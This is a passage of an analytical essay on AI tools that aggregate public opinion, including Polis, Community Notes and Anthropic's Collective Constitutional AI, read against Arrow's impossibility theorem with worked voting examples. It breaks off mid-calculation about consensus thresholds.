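# AI systems that aggregate the popular will, and the impossibility theorems of social choice

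## The popular will and the theorems about combining preferences

The popular will is what a population as a whole wants, as distinct from what each of its members wants. People usually look for it through elections, referendums and opinion polls. Researchers and companies have recently built or proposed AI systems that would identify it more directly. Some write a statement that a divided group can accept, some turn public comments into rules for AI models, and some predict how each citizen would vote. All of them have to combine many people's preferences into one result, a task studied mathematically in social choice theory. The field's most famous finding dates from 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no procedure for combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of conditions, each of which looks modest by itself. It is hard to say in general how much trouble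 this makes for the AI systems, partly because political scientists have never agreed on how much trouble it makes for ordinary elections.

### Replacing the ballot with free text

Proponents of these systems complain that ballots convey too little of what citizens want. A citizen may hold detailed and partly conflicting views on taxes, schools, policing and foreign wars, but on election day has to express them all by choosing one of two parties, or sometimes one of four or five. Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), an essay that draws on joint work with the AI researcher Tantum Collins, compares the ballot to a restaurant menu. Restaurants use menus because the cooks cannot have a long conversation with every diner, so they never learn most of what the diner wants. Engineers call a channel that drops information in this way "lossy". Ballots exist for a similar reason, since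 legislators cannot have a conversation with a hundred million people.

Language models might change that. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes ordinary prose as input and produces prose in reply. Tantum Collins gives the fullest version of the argument in *Democracy on Mars 3*, which is written as advice to imaginary Martians who can design a democracy from nothing. A ballot shows officials which option a voter prefers, but not why, what the voter would give up to get it, or whether the voter has held the opinion for years or settled on it that morning. A conversation could bring all of this out, and software could hold millions at once.

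Collins describes a modest use and an ambitious one. In the modest use, the model advises individual voters. It might point out to someone who wants both lower taxes and better local schools that these goals conflict, and help that person decide how to fill in an ordinary ballot. In the ambitious use, every citizen has an AI representative, and the representatives deliberate with one another to produce legislation without a ballot. According to Collins, this would remove both the bottleneck and agenda setting, which is the power to decide which options people get to choose among.

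Schneier worries about privacy and about letting machines work out what to do while people stop deliberating. Collins expects biases that users cannot see, and doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between helping a person sort out contradictory views and talking the person into new ones. These are serious worries, but they all concern communication between the citizen and the system. Even if that communication were perfect and the system had an exact record of what every citizen wants, it would still have to get from that record to a single law. Collins has the representatives "optimizing for some measure of collective well-being", and most of social choice theory is about what that measure could be.

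In 1982 the political scientist William Riker, who helped bring Arrow's result into the study of politics, made the point with a thought experiment about an observer, Zeus, who knows the true tastes of every voter. Riker held that even Zeus could not predict the group's choice without also knowing the method of counting, because "the social choice depends not simply on the wills of individuals". *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) quotes the thought experiment at the start of its survey of Riker's influence. The free-text proposals aim to build a system like Zeus, with no bottleneck in learning what voters want.

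### Twenty-three voters

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of Riker's point in discussing how companies train language models. In the usual method, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Engineers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like a given text, and then train the language model further to produce text with high predicted scores. If the people disagree, fitting the reward model combines their preferences somehow, whether or not anybody decided how. Conitzer and colleagues would rather that developers made this decision knowingly.

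In the example, 23 voters rank three alternatives. An alternative is any one of the options among which a group chooses, so A, B and C could be candidates, policies or three drafts of a public statement. The full list of everyone's preferences is the profile:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

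An aggregation rule turns a profile into one collective choice or ranking. Under plurality, the rule used in British and most American elections, only first places count. B has nine first places, A has eight and C has six, so B wins.

Under instant runoff, the alternative with the fewest first-place votes drops out, and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice. Here C drops out. Four of its six supporters rank A second and two rank B second, so A wins 12 to 11.

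The Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, gives an alternative two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20. C wins despite having the fewest first places because hardly anyone ranks it last.

So each alternative wins under one rule, although no voter's preferences have changed. Comparing the alternatives in pairs does not settle the matter, because each one loses to another. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, the largest margin of the three. This is a majority cycle, a pattern that Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The cycle arises from combining the rankings, since each of the 23 voters ranks the alternatives consistently.

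When majority preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can control the result. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the group votes in two rounds, with the winner of the first round facing the remaining alternative in the second. If the chair opens with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. Opening with B against C leads to a victory for A, and opening with A against C leads to a victory for B. The alternative introduced last always wins, so a chair who knows the voters' preferences can get any of the three results and truthfully report that a majority voted for it.

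Some rules break cycles, including ranked pairs and the Schulze method, which one of the AI systems uses. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest of the conflicting majorities. Here it ignores the 12 to 11 vote for A over B, which leaves the order B, C, A. This is reasonable when the margin is one vote, but a supporter of A could still ask why a majority of the voters should be ignored, and that question can't be answered from the profile.

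If each of the 23 people wrote ten pages of free text, and an ideal language model recovered their rankings without error, the result would still be the table above. The pages might also contain something the table lacks, such as how strongly each person feels. That information could offer a way around the theorem, but only if the strength of one person's preference can be compared with another's. Arrow thought it could not, and built his theorem on rankings alone.

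### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and Borda, and later Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) and the economist Duncan Black, studied how particular voting rules behave. Arrow instead listed properties that one might want a rule to have and asked which rules have them. The five conditions below follow the modern form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). The set of alternatives and the set of voters are fixed, and each voter submits a ranking, possibly with ties.

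1. Unrestricted domain: the rule yields a result for every possible profile, whatever the voters turn out to prefer.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of the alternatives from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, then x stands above y in the collective ranking.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no single voter whose strict preferences always prevail, in every profile, whatever the others prefer.
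5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y. If every voter compares x and y the same way in two profiles, x and y must come out in the same order in both.

Arrow proved that when there are three or more alternatives, no aggregation rule satisfies all five.

The fifth condition is the least intuitive, and most voting rules in actual use violate it. Four of the 23 voters rank the alternatives C, A, B. If two of them move A to last place, their ranking becomes C, B, A, and no voter has changed how they rank B against C. Yet B gains two Borda points, the totals become 26 for B, 25 for C and 18 for A, and B overtakes C because two people changed their view of A. Plurality also violates the condition. If those two voters had instead moved A to first place, A would have led B by ten to nine rather than trailing by eight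 to nine, although no voter would have changed how they rank A against B.

Head-to-head majority voting never does this, since its comparison of B and C involves only B and C. It fails the second condition because it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

No cleverer rule escapes the impossibility, again because of cycles. A group of voters is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one alternative to another, the collective ranking agrees with them. Weak Pareto makes the whole electorate decisive. The proof works by finding smaller and smaller decisive groups until one person remains.

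The proof first needs a preliminary step. Suppose a group gets its way on one pair, x over y, even when everybody outside the group prefers y. Then it gets its way on every pair. For x over z, suppose the group's members rank x first, y second and z third, while everybody else puts y above both x and z. The group gets its way on the first pair, so the result places x above y. All voters prefer y to z, so by weak Pareto the result places y above z. Because the result must be an ordering, it also places x above z. The outsiders may rank x and z either way, and by independence no other comparison can affect that pair. So the group gets its way on x over z whatever the outsiders think, and similar steps reach all the remaining pairs.

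Any decisive group of two or more people can be split into two parts, L and R. Let the members of L rank x, y, z, the members of R rank z, x, y, and everyone else rank y, z, x, as in Condorcet's paradox. Everyone in the decisive group prefers x to y, so x comes out above y. If x also comes out above z, L has prevailed against everyone else, because only L prefers x to z. If x does not come out above z, then z is at least level with x and therefore above y, so R has prevailed against everyone else, because only R prefers z to y. In both cases a smaller group has won one pair against all opposition, so by the preliminary step it is decisive on every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive voter, which the fourth condition forbids.

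Theorists have tried giving up each condition in turn. Giving up the strict ordering helps little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if only strict collective preferences must be consistent, and ties need not be, the available rules are oligarchies, in which some fixed group prevails when it is unanimous and each member has a veto. One can also drop the demand that the rule handle every profile. If all the voters judge the alternatives along one common scale, say from cheap to expensive, and like them less the further they lie from a favourite point, then majority cycles disappear for any odd number of voters. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that, in general, anyone who starts from rankings and wants neither dictators nor vetoes has to weaken independence. Many rules then become available, but they can give different results, as in the example of the 23 voters.

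Arrow later said that most systems will not work badly all the time, and that he had proved only that all of them can work badly at times. His theorem does not show that every vote goes wrong, or even that most do. His first condition requires a rule to succeed on every logically possible profile, so a single failure disqualifies it. Three alternatives can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three voters can produce 2,197 profiles, and 23 voters about 4 × 10²⁵.

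Not every disagreement between rules comes from a cycle. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie works through an electorate of 100 in which 40 people rank A, B, C, 35 rank C, B, A, and 25 rank B, C, A. Plurality elects A, whom 60 of the 100 voters put last. Instant runoff eliminates B, whose 25 supporters move to C, and C wins. But B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, and also has the highest Borda score. As with the 23 voters, three rules produce three winners, but here most people who look at the numbers will feel that B has the best claim and that the other two results are mistakes. It is much harder to feel that way about any candidate in the 23-voter example.

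### Riker's inference and Mackie's reply

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker turned these results into a claim about democracy. He thought that social choice theory had refuted populism, by which he meant the belief that voting discovers what the people want, and that what the people want therefore has moral authority. Dowding (2006) separates the several layers of his argument in *Can Populism Be Defended?*

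Riker uses the table of 23 voters, or any table like it, against the strong populist, who believes that there is one correct representation of the people's preferences. Different rules give different results from the same preferences, every rule violates some reasonable condition, and there is no independent measurement of the popular will to test them against, so a result is partly a product of the rule. Riker called such results arbitrary, meaning that they cannot be said to mirror the preferences and nothing else. As Dowding stresses, he did not mean that they are random or unpredictable.

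A populist with a weaker position might concede this and say that a community can adopt a rule, such as Borda, and agree to treat its winners as the popular will. Riker objected that the result can be manipulated. Voters can misreport their preferences to get a better result, and leaders can choose the order of votes, as the chair did with A, B and C, or introduce a new issue to split a majority. An outsider sees only the totals and cannot tell whether any of this has happened. So even under an agreed rule, nobody knows whether the same option would have won with sincere votes and a neutral agenda. In Riker's words, populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham, 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*).

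A principal is the person or group whose will an agent, an official or a system actually carries out. If Riker is right, the people cannot fully be the principal of a collective decision, because they have no collective will that exists before the rule and the agenda do. His argument still allows for a much more limited kind of democracy, which he called liberal, in which elections matter because voters can use them to remove officials.

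Riker used real cases as well as blackboard examples. In one that he retold, scientists ranked possible sets of trajectories for a spacecraft. When analysts applied four counting methods to the rankings, two methods led to one set and two to another, while plurality would have led to a third. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports a later example, Warren Smith's analysis of the 2009 Romanian presidential election, in which Traian Basescu beat Mircea Geoana in the runoff by 50.33 per cent to 49.66. Campaign polls that matched the leading candidates in pairs suggested that voters preferred Crin Antonescu to Basescu, Basescu to Geoana, and Geoana to Antonescu. Smith put the probability of at least one such cycle above 99 per cent, though the official count showed no sign of one.

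Mackie came to this literature late, after years as a founder of a forestry workers' cooperative, a lobbyist and an aide to a county politician. Mackie was astonished that the models bore no relation to the politics practised in those jobs. *Democracy Defended* is Mackie's long reply, and it relies mainly on evidence.

Studies of real voters' preferences find that cycles are absent or trivial, and that the common voting rules, which give different results in contrived examples, mostly agree. The early calculations that alarmed Riker assumed an "impartial culture", in which every possible ranking is equally common among the voters. On that assumption, a cycle becomes close to certain as the number of alternatives grows. No real population is like that, because people live in the same world and share many concerns, so their rankings resemble each other. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social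 Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, points out that the impartial culture is the assumption that makes cycles most likely, and that with slight departures from it, cycles become rarer as the number of voters grows. According to Mackie's chapter *New dimensions*, Riker eventually conceded that uncontrived cycles are quite rare.

Mackie then turned to the contrived ones, going through Riker's historical cases one at a time, including Lincoln's election in 1860 and several famous amendments in the American Congress. In each case, Mackie argues that the manipulation did not happen or that the evidence for it is very weak. Dowding, who is closer to Riker overall, calls this the finest part of the book. It also exposes an error in Riker's reasoning, since being sometimes unsure whether a vote was honest does not mean that we can never be sure.

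In a later chapter of the book, *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, Mackie also criticizes Riker's own alternative, arguing that if results are arbitrary, liberal elections remove officials at random and protect nobody. This argument seems weaker because, as Dowding replies, Riker needs only a positive correlation between governing badly and losing office, and an election can provide that without revealing any popular will.

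Mackie is closer to right than Riker about how often cycles occur, at least in the elections that people have studied. The Romanian case suggests that some cycles go unnoticed because nobody collects the rankings that would reveal them, but a handful of cases falls far short of supporting Riker's original belief that cycles are nearly everywhere. It is less clear how far this finding applies to AI systems, because the evidence comes mostly from large electorates choosing among a few well-known candidates. A system that asks a few dozen people about a long list of machine-written statements has fewer voters, so it gets less of the protection that Mackie finds in large numbers. It also has more alternatives, so there are more triples in which a cycle could occur. People's opinions about such statements may be orderly enough for this not to matter, but one would have to check each system.

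The theoretical side of the dispute is more even. Mackie denies that independence of irrelevant alternatives belongs among Arrow's conditions, and notes that almost all participants in experiments reject it. In the American presidential election of 2000, the condition means that the ranking of Gore against Bush can't depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right, since he wasn't running. But the ranking also can't depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was a candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which gives this example, adds that very little has been written to justify the condition, though so much depends on it. If Mackie is right, violating independence is not a serious fault, and the Borda count, which violates it, is a perfectly good way to find out what people want.

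Dowding answers with the example of a party where five members of a business school and four teetotal theologians must choose one kind of drink to share. The university requires them to use the Borda count. Of the six drinks on the list, the business school ranks beer first and coffee second, while the theologians rank coffee first and beer last. Coffee wins by 40 points to 25. An organiser who wants alcohol then persuades the caterer to add wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school prefers all four to coffee, and the theologians rank them all below beer. Nobody has changed their ranking of beer relative to coffee, but beer now wins by 61 points to 56. The theologians could respond by voting insincerely.

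Beer beats every other drink head to head from the start, so there is no majority cycle here. The rarity of cycles therefore doesn't protect against what the organiser did, which was to win by lengthening the list. This matters for the claim that free text would abolish agenda setting. Collins is right that citizens who can write anything are no longer confined to the options on a ballot. But somebody still has to turn their writing into particular alternatives before anyone can count preferences, and if a language model does this, adding four more alternatives takes almost no effort.

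## Polis: selecting statements that opposed groups both accept

In Polis, an open-source web tool that dates from 2012, participants write the alternatives themselves as short statements and vote on one another's. The software then looks for statements that win support from people who otherwise disagree. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) lists local and national governments in Taiwan, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States among its users. The AI company Anthropic has also used Polis to collect public input on rules for its models. The voting and scoring require no language model and rely on two statistical methods that are decades old.

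### From votes to opinion groups

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the people behind the software, describes how it works. An organiser opens a conversation with a short description of the subject and usually a few opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to each other, which makes it harder to drag the conversation off topic, but anyone can submit a new statement for the others to vote on.

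Polis stores votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, using 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most cells are usually empty, because few people respond to every statement. Polis fills each empty cell with the statement's average vote so far and leaves out participants who have cast fewer than seven votes.

In a conversation with 100 statements, each participant now has a list of 100 numbers, which is a position in a 100-dimensional space. Principal components analysis reduces this to a flat map while keeping as much as it can of the variation among participants. This works because votes tend to be correlated. If the people who think Uber's drivers are safer mostly also think its service is better, and its critics reject both statements, then a single line from supporters to critics captures most of the variation in both votes. The map's first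 axis is the line along which participants' votes vary most. The second is at right angles to it and captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. People who have voted little end up near the middle because most of their numbers are averages, so Polis moves them outwards, doubling the distance from the centre for someone who has voted on 25 of the 100 statements.

Polis then uses k-means clustering to divide the participants on the map into opinion groups. To find three groups, for example, the algorithm places three centres on the map and assigns every participant to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, reassigns everybody, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis tries every number of groups from two to five and chooses the number that makes participants most similar to their own group and least similar to the others.

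Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, questions all of these steps. Filling in the empty cells attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Principal components analysis was not designed for yes-or-no votes. K-means keeps the total distance between participants and their group's centre small, which can leave some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views. The filled-in votes only affect where people appear on the map, so the first objection is less serious than it may seem. Polis counts real votes when it works out how many members of a group agree with a statement.

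### The group-aware consensus score

For each group g and each statement c, Polis estimates a rate of agreement:

P(g, c) = (1 + number in g who agreed with c) / (2 + number in g who voted on c)

Passes count as votes here, so a pass lowers the rate just as a disagreement does. The added 1 and 2 prevent a statement with only one or two votes from scoring 0 or 100 per cent. The group-aware consensus of a statement is the product of these rates over all the groups:

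C(c) = P(g₁, c) × P(g₂, c) × …

Suppose everyone in two groups, one of 708 people and one of 386, votes on statements X and Y. With groups this large, the added 1 and 2 make almost no difference.

| Statement | Agreement in the group of 708 | Agreement in the group of 386 | Agreement overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 |
| Y | 80% | 75% | 78% | 0.60 |

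About 48 more people support X than Y, but Y has the higher group-aware consensus. Multiplying the rates heavily penalises a statement that is unpopular in any one group, whatever the group's size. Small and colleagues chose the formula partly to protect minorities from being outvoted.

Members of the smaller group therefore have more influence per head. One more agreement with X from the group of 386 raises its score nearly three times as much as one more from the group of 708. A supporter of X could reasonably ask why 48 people should not count. Such scores assume that a statement represents a population if otherwise dissimilar people endorse it, which Revel and Pénigaud (2025) call the "bridging hypothesis" in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. Somebody who thinks the popular will is whatever most people want will reject this view of it.

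Group-aware consensus has a practical advantage in consultations that anyone can join. If one side doubles its turnout and the new supporters vote like the existing ones, total agreement shifts in that side's favour, while group-aware consensus stays about the same as long as participants are still sorted into roughly the same groups.

### Whether the score escapes Arrow's theorem

Polis appears to avoid Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings, because it never asks anyone to rank anything. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that choosing statements by their total agreement is the same as approval voting, in which voters mark every alternative they find acceptable and the one with the most marks wins. The total for X depends only on the votes on X, so if people's votes on X and Y stay the same, no third statement can change which of the two comes first. There can't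 be a majority cycle either, because numerical totals can always be put in order. Group-aware consensus would have the same properties if the groups were fixed in advance, for example by electoral district.

But Polis computes the groups from the votes on all the statements. Suppose X and Y belong to a conversation about ride-hailing, and the groups of 708 and 386 are its supporters and opponents. Participants then add forty statements about parking, an issue that divides the same people differently. A subject with more statements contributes more of the variation in the table, so parking may become the main axis of the map. If each new group has about the same mixture of opinions on ride-hailing as the whole population, about 83 per cent of each will agree with X and 78 per cent with Y. X then scores about 0.68 and Y about 0.61, so X overtakes Y although nobody has changed a vote on either.

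This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, or the nearest equivalent for votes that are not rankings. Even if the parking statements had been there from the start, the groups could shift in the same way if people changed only their votes on those statements. Polis thus has much the same weakness as the Borda count. But anyone can work out with pencil and paper how adding wine and gin to a list of drinks will affect a Borda count, while the effect of forty new statements on a Polis score depends on two statistical procedures. That makes Polis harder to manipulate deliberately, but it also makes manipulation harder to notice.

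If the groups are meant to be the real blocs in a population, one could defend the regrouping as a better estimate of them, because it draws on more statements. I find this convincing when the added statements are about the same subject, but less so in the parking example, where both divisions are real and we can't tell from the votes alone which one a statement on ride-hailing should bridge.

The same votes can produce different groups in Polis. It updates the map as votes arrive, and each update starts from the result of the last, so the groups depend partly on the order of voting. Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes of 112 conversations, without that history, and the number of groups changed in 42, usually upwards. Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed groups are better. An aggregation rule in Arrow's sense always gives the same result for the same profile, which Polis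 doesn't guarantee. The software also never reports more than five groups, so a sixth faction would get no separate protection. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose guarantees for every subset of voters instead.

Polis avoids some of the difficulty because it doesn't have to choose between statements. A government can accept a dozen popular statements at once if they are compatible. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the tool does less well at ranking or prioritising options. If there is money for only one of three popular projects, officials need to know which one people prefer, and they face the problem of the 23 voters again.

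### Community Notes

The social network X uses the same idea to decide which corrections to show beneath posts. In its Community Notes system, users write notes and other users rate how helpful they are. Ranking by agreement across divides, rather than by total approval, is known as bridging-based ranking. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the model's prediction of how user u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

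Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously the user rates notes in general, and f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. It rises when users at both ends of the scale like a note, but stays low when one end likes it and the other doesn't, because the viewpoint term accounts for that split.

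A note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear, and the fitting method holds i_n down while a note has few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examined about 530,000 notes that met all the main requirements except this threshold, and found that about a third would pass if they continued to receive ratings like those they already had. Whether readers see these notes therefore depends heavily on how much caution X has built into the model. Because X fits all the terms together, ratings of other notes can also move a note across the threshold, much as votes on parking can change the score of a statement about ride-hailing.

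### Seeds, moderation and display order

Small and colleagues want Polis to shift agenda-setting power from the people who run a consultation to those who take part. It does this to some extent, since participants write most of the statements. But a good deal of power stays with the designer, meaning whoever chooses a system's participants, questions, alternatives, aggregation rule and cut-offs. In Polis, the software's developers and the organisers of each conversation divide this role between them.

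Gelauff studied 119 conversations with at least 100 voters each. Organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before voting began, and in 61 per cent of the conversations they added more later. They can also reject participants' statements, and in the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify, they rejected about 45 per cent of some 37,000 submissions. A few large conversations account for much of this, and the typical rate was lower. Participants never learn whether a moderator has rejected their statement. Polis also excludes rejected statements when it calculates the map, so a moderator who removes the parking statements as irrelevant may change the scores of X and Y, even though both remain in the conversation. Small and colleagues concede that Polis "relies on the presence of benevolent moderators".

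The order in which Polis shows statements matters because people usually leave before seeing them all. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, the median participant voted on 15 per cent of those available. Since 2018 Polis has been designed to favour statements that are new, that attract agreement and few passes, or that help to place people on the map. Gelauff calculates that a statement everyone has accepted gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one everyone has rejected after ten votes, and 961 times after thirty. A few unsympathetic early voters can therefore make a statement much less likely to be shown. From March 2025 to July 2026 a programming error switched the weighting off, so every statement had an equal chance of being shown.

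### Ride-hailing in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis began in 2015, when vTaiwan, a public consultation process that civic technologists had helped set up, addressed whether and how Uber should operate in Taiwan. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook for other participants. Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part and that about 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive statements, and the software excluded people who had cast too few votes, leaving 98 statements and 1,238 participants. According to *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, the average participant voted on only about 5 per cent of the submitted statements.

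The participants fell into two groups, for and against Uber. The first axis of the map captured 22 per cent of the variation in the votes and the second 6.2 per cent, so the map left out more than 70 per cent. Some of that is presumably noise, but some may reflect other divisions among the participants.

Both groups nevertheless supported statements about passenger safety, fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. Wording made a large difference. Opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. One of the most popular statements was that the government should face the challenges posed by Uber while raising the standard of taxis. Both sides could accept this, and it helps a minister decide what a regulation should contain, but it doesn't settle whether Uber should be allowed to operate, the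 question that had divided them.

In the vTaiwan process, the online results were taken into face-to-face discussions meant to lead to law. Small and colleagues call vTaiwan their most consequential work with a government and say that Polis has directly affected legislation. They are describing their own product, though, and its influence is hard to separate from that of the meetings that followed. vTaiwan has continued to use Polis on a smaller scale. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a December 2024 consultation on AI regulation in which 104 people voted online and 44 attended a workshop in Taipei.

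### Bowling Green, Kentucky

Warren County, which includes the city of Bowling Green, expects to grow from about 150,000 residents to 233,000 by 2050. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, it used Polis to ask people what they wanted the area to become. The project's public report, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, by Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped to run the project, reports 3,940 ideas. The average participant therefore voted on about 131 ideas, only around 3 per cent of the total.

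Moderators had already shortened the list. Horowitz (2025), in *BG 2050*, reported during the campaign that nearly 3,500 of about 5,500 submitted statements remained after moderation, with the others removed mainly for redundancy. When the number of statements on a subject affects the map, deciding what counts as a duplicate also affects the groups.

After the voting, Jigsaw's Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini language model, sorted the ideas into topics and summarized them. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* says that this took minutes, when people would have needed days or weeks. The public report marks the AI-written summaries with an asterisk and advises readers to verify conclusions before using them to make decisions. In a typical summary, residents showed "strong support" for expanding arts and culture. This is convenient for a busy official,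 but nobody voted on that statement, which combines hundreds of separate votes.

Doug Gorman, the head of the county government, said in the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that it was gratifying to see so much consensus. His example was redeveloping the riverfront, which had more than 80 per cent positive feedback. That is high, but agreement is normal on Polis. In Gelauff's sample, nearly 82 per cent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. People may mostly submit ideas that they expect others to like, and a wish for a better riverfront doesn't include the cost.

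Volunteers in eight groups, covering subjects such as housing, public health and tourism, studied the results alongside their own ideas and wrote recommendations, so the highest-scoring statements did not become policy directly. A local consultancy then combined the recommendations with guidance from a steering committee. BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) went to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026 with nine priority initiatives. One of them, on quality of life, includes riverfront development. The first is a coordinated effort to tell the area's story "with 'Oneness'", while the public report had highlighted grocery stores, sidewalks and traffic on Scottsville Road. Polis had not set priorities, so someone had to choose, and the volunteers may have had good reasons for their choices. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) calls the document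 the basis for a new comprehensive plan, so the consultation has had some effect on government, though it is hard to tell how much of the plan would have been different without it.

The project stored no demographic data, so nobody can check how closely the 7,890 participants resembled the rest of the county. A national successor, We the People, tried to address this by recruiting differently. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* reports that it brought together about 2,500 randomly chosen Americans from every congressional district, balanced by age, race, gender and party. Other organisations are adapting the software. Gelauff lists a version for the British Department for Education in 2025 and 2026, and notes that by August 2026 Voxit, the platform for Finland's national deployment, had replaced Polis's engine for computing opinion groups with a separate implementation.

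## Public input into AI constitutions at Anthropic and OpenAI

In Bowling Green, volunteers and a steering committee turned the Polis results into a plan. A company that wants public input to shape a language model has to convert the results into a form it can use in training, so engineers and other language models do much of the interpreting. The usual form is an AI constitution, a written list of principles for training a model or judging its behaviour.

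Anthropic built a training method called Constitutional AI around a list of principles, or constitution. A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a grading model picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." These picks train a reward model, which guides the rest of the training, much as it does when human raters make the picks. Anthropic's employees compiled the constitution for its model Claude. Anthropic conceded in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) that this gives developers an "outsized role" in selecting a model's values. So the company ran an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, in which about a thousand Americans used Polis to propose principles and vote on them. A later paper with the same title (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) lists the decisions the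 team had to make during the experiment.

### Choosing people and statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population in age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which its tools did not track. To qualify, people had to report in two multiple-choice questions that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. The team added this screen because pilot participants had submitted spam and off-topic statements.

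Huang and colleagues assume that the screen did not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much easier condition to meet than having read about AI and discussed it. People who follow AI news may want different things from AI than people who don't, and the models will affect both groups. Huang and colleagues do say that they avoid strong claims about the will of the American public as a whole.

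The published counts of participants differ. The paper gives 1,002, but the two opinion groups that Polis found have 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094. (The example of statements X and Y above used these group sizes.) The group figures probably come from the raw data, since Anthropic notes that its picture of the groups dates from before the team removed invalid participants. The reported average of 34 votes per person also fits the larger number better, because 38,252 votes from 1,002 people would be about 38 each.

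The team started the conversation with 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused about what to write. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have affected the result much, because participants soon added many more statements. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 final principles, which allows a rough check. Nine of the 21 seeds are recognisable there, alone or merged with other statements, and five of those nine are among the seven inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Somewhat under half of all the statements people voted on were also included, so the seeds were included at about the same rate as the rest. The seeds may still have shaped participants' ideas of what a rule should look like, as they were meant to.

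Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275, fewer than one in four, remained after moderation. That is a much smaller share than in the Polis conversations that Gelauff studied. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria set in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and statements too badly phrased to understand, but where possible it rewrote a statement instead of deleting it.

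It also removed proposals that it considered irrelevant or technically impossible. One was "The AI should report illegal activity", which it rejected because the model had no means of reporting anything. This was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but a model that can send emails could report a crime, and whether it should is a question about values on which many people would have a view. Because the moderators filtered proposals by feasibility, they limited the public's list to what one model could do at the time.

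### The cut-off at 95 ideas

The team scored the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together each opinion group's rate of agreement with a statement. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. To set a cutoff, the team counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and found 95. It then took the public's statements in descending order of score until they also contained 95 ideas, which made the effective threshold 0.723.

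Huang and colleagues give two reasons for this. They did not know how the training method would cope with a constitution of a very different length, and keeping the two documents similar made it easier to compare the resulting models. These are good reasons in an experiment about training, but they have nothing to do with what the public wants, and the team acknowledges that there was no "true" reference point for a threshold. If Anthropic's employees had written a somewhat longer constitution, the statement in the middle of the public's ranking, at 0.70, would have become a principle.

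With a fixed number of places, whether a statement is included also depends on the votes for other statements. If participants had submitted a dozen more ideas that nearly everyone liked, the dozen lowest-ranked statements on the list would have been dropped, even though nobody had changed a vote on them. An approval threshold announced before the vote would not have this effect, at least if the groups stayed the same.

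The number 0.723 means little without the number of groups, because every additional group adds another factor below one to the product. Suppose a statement has 90 per cent agreement in every group:

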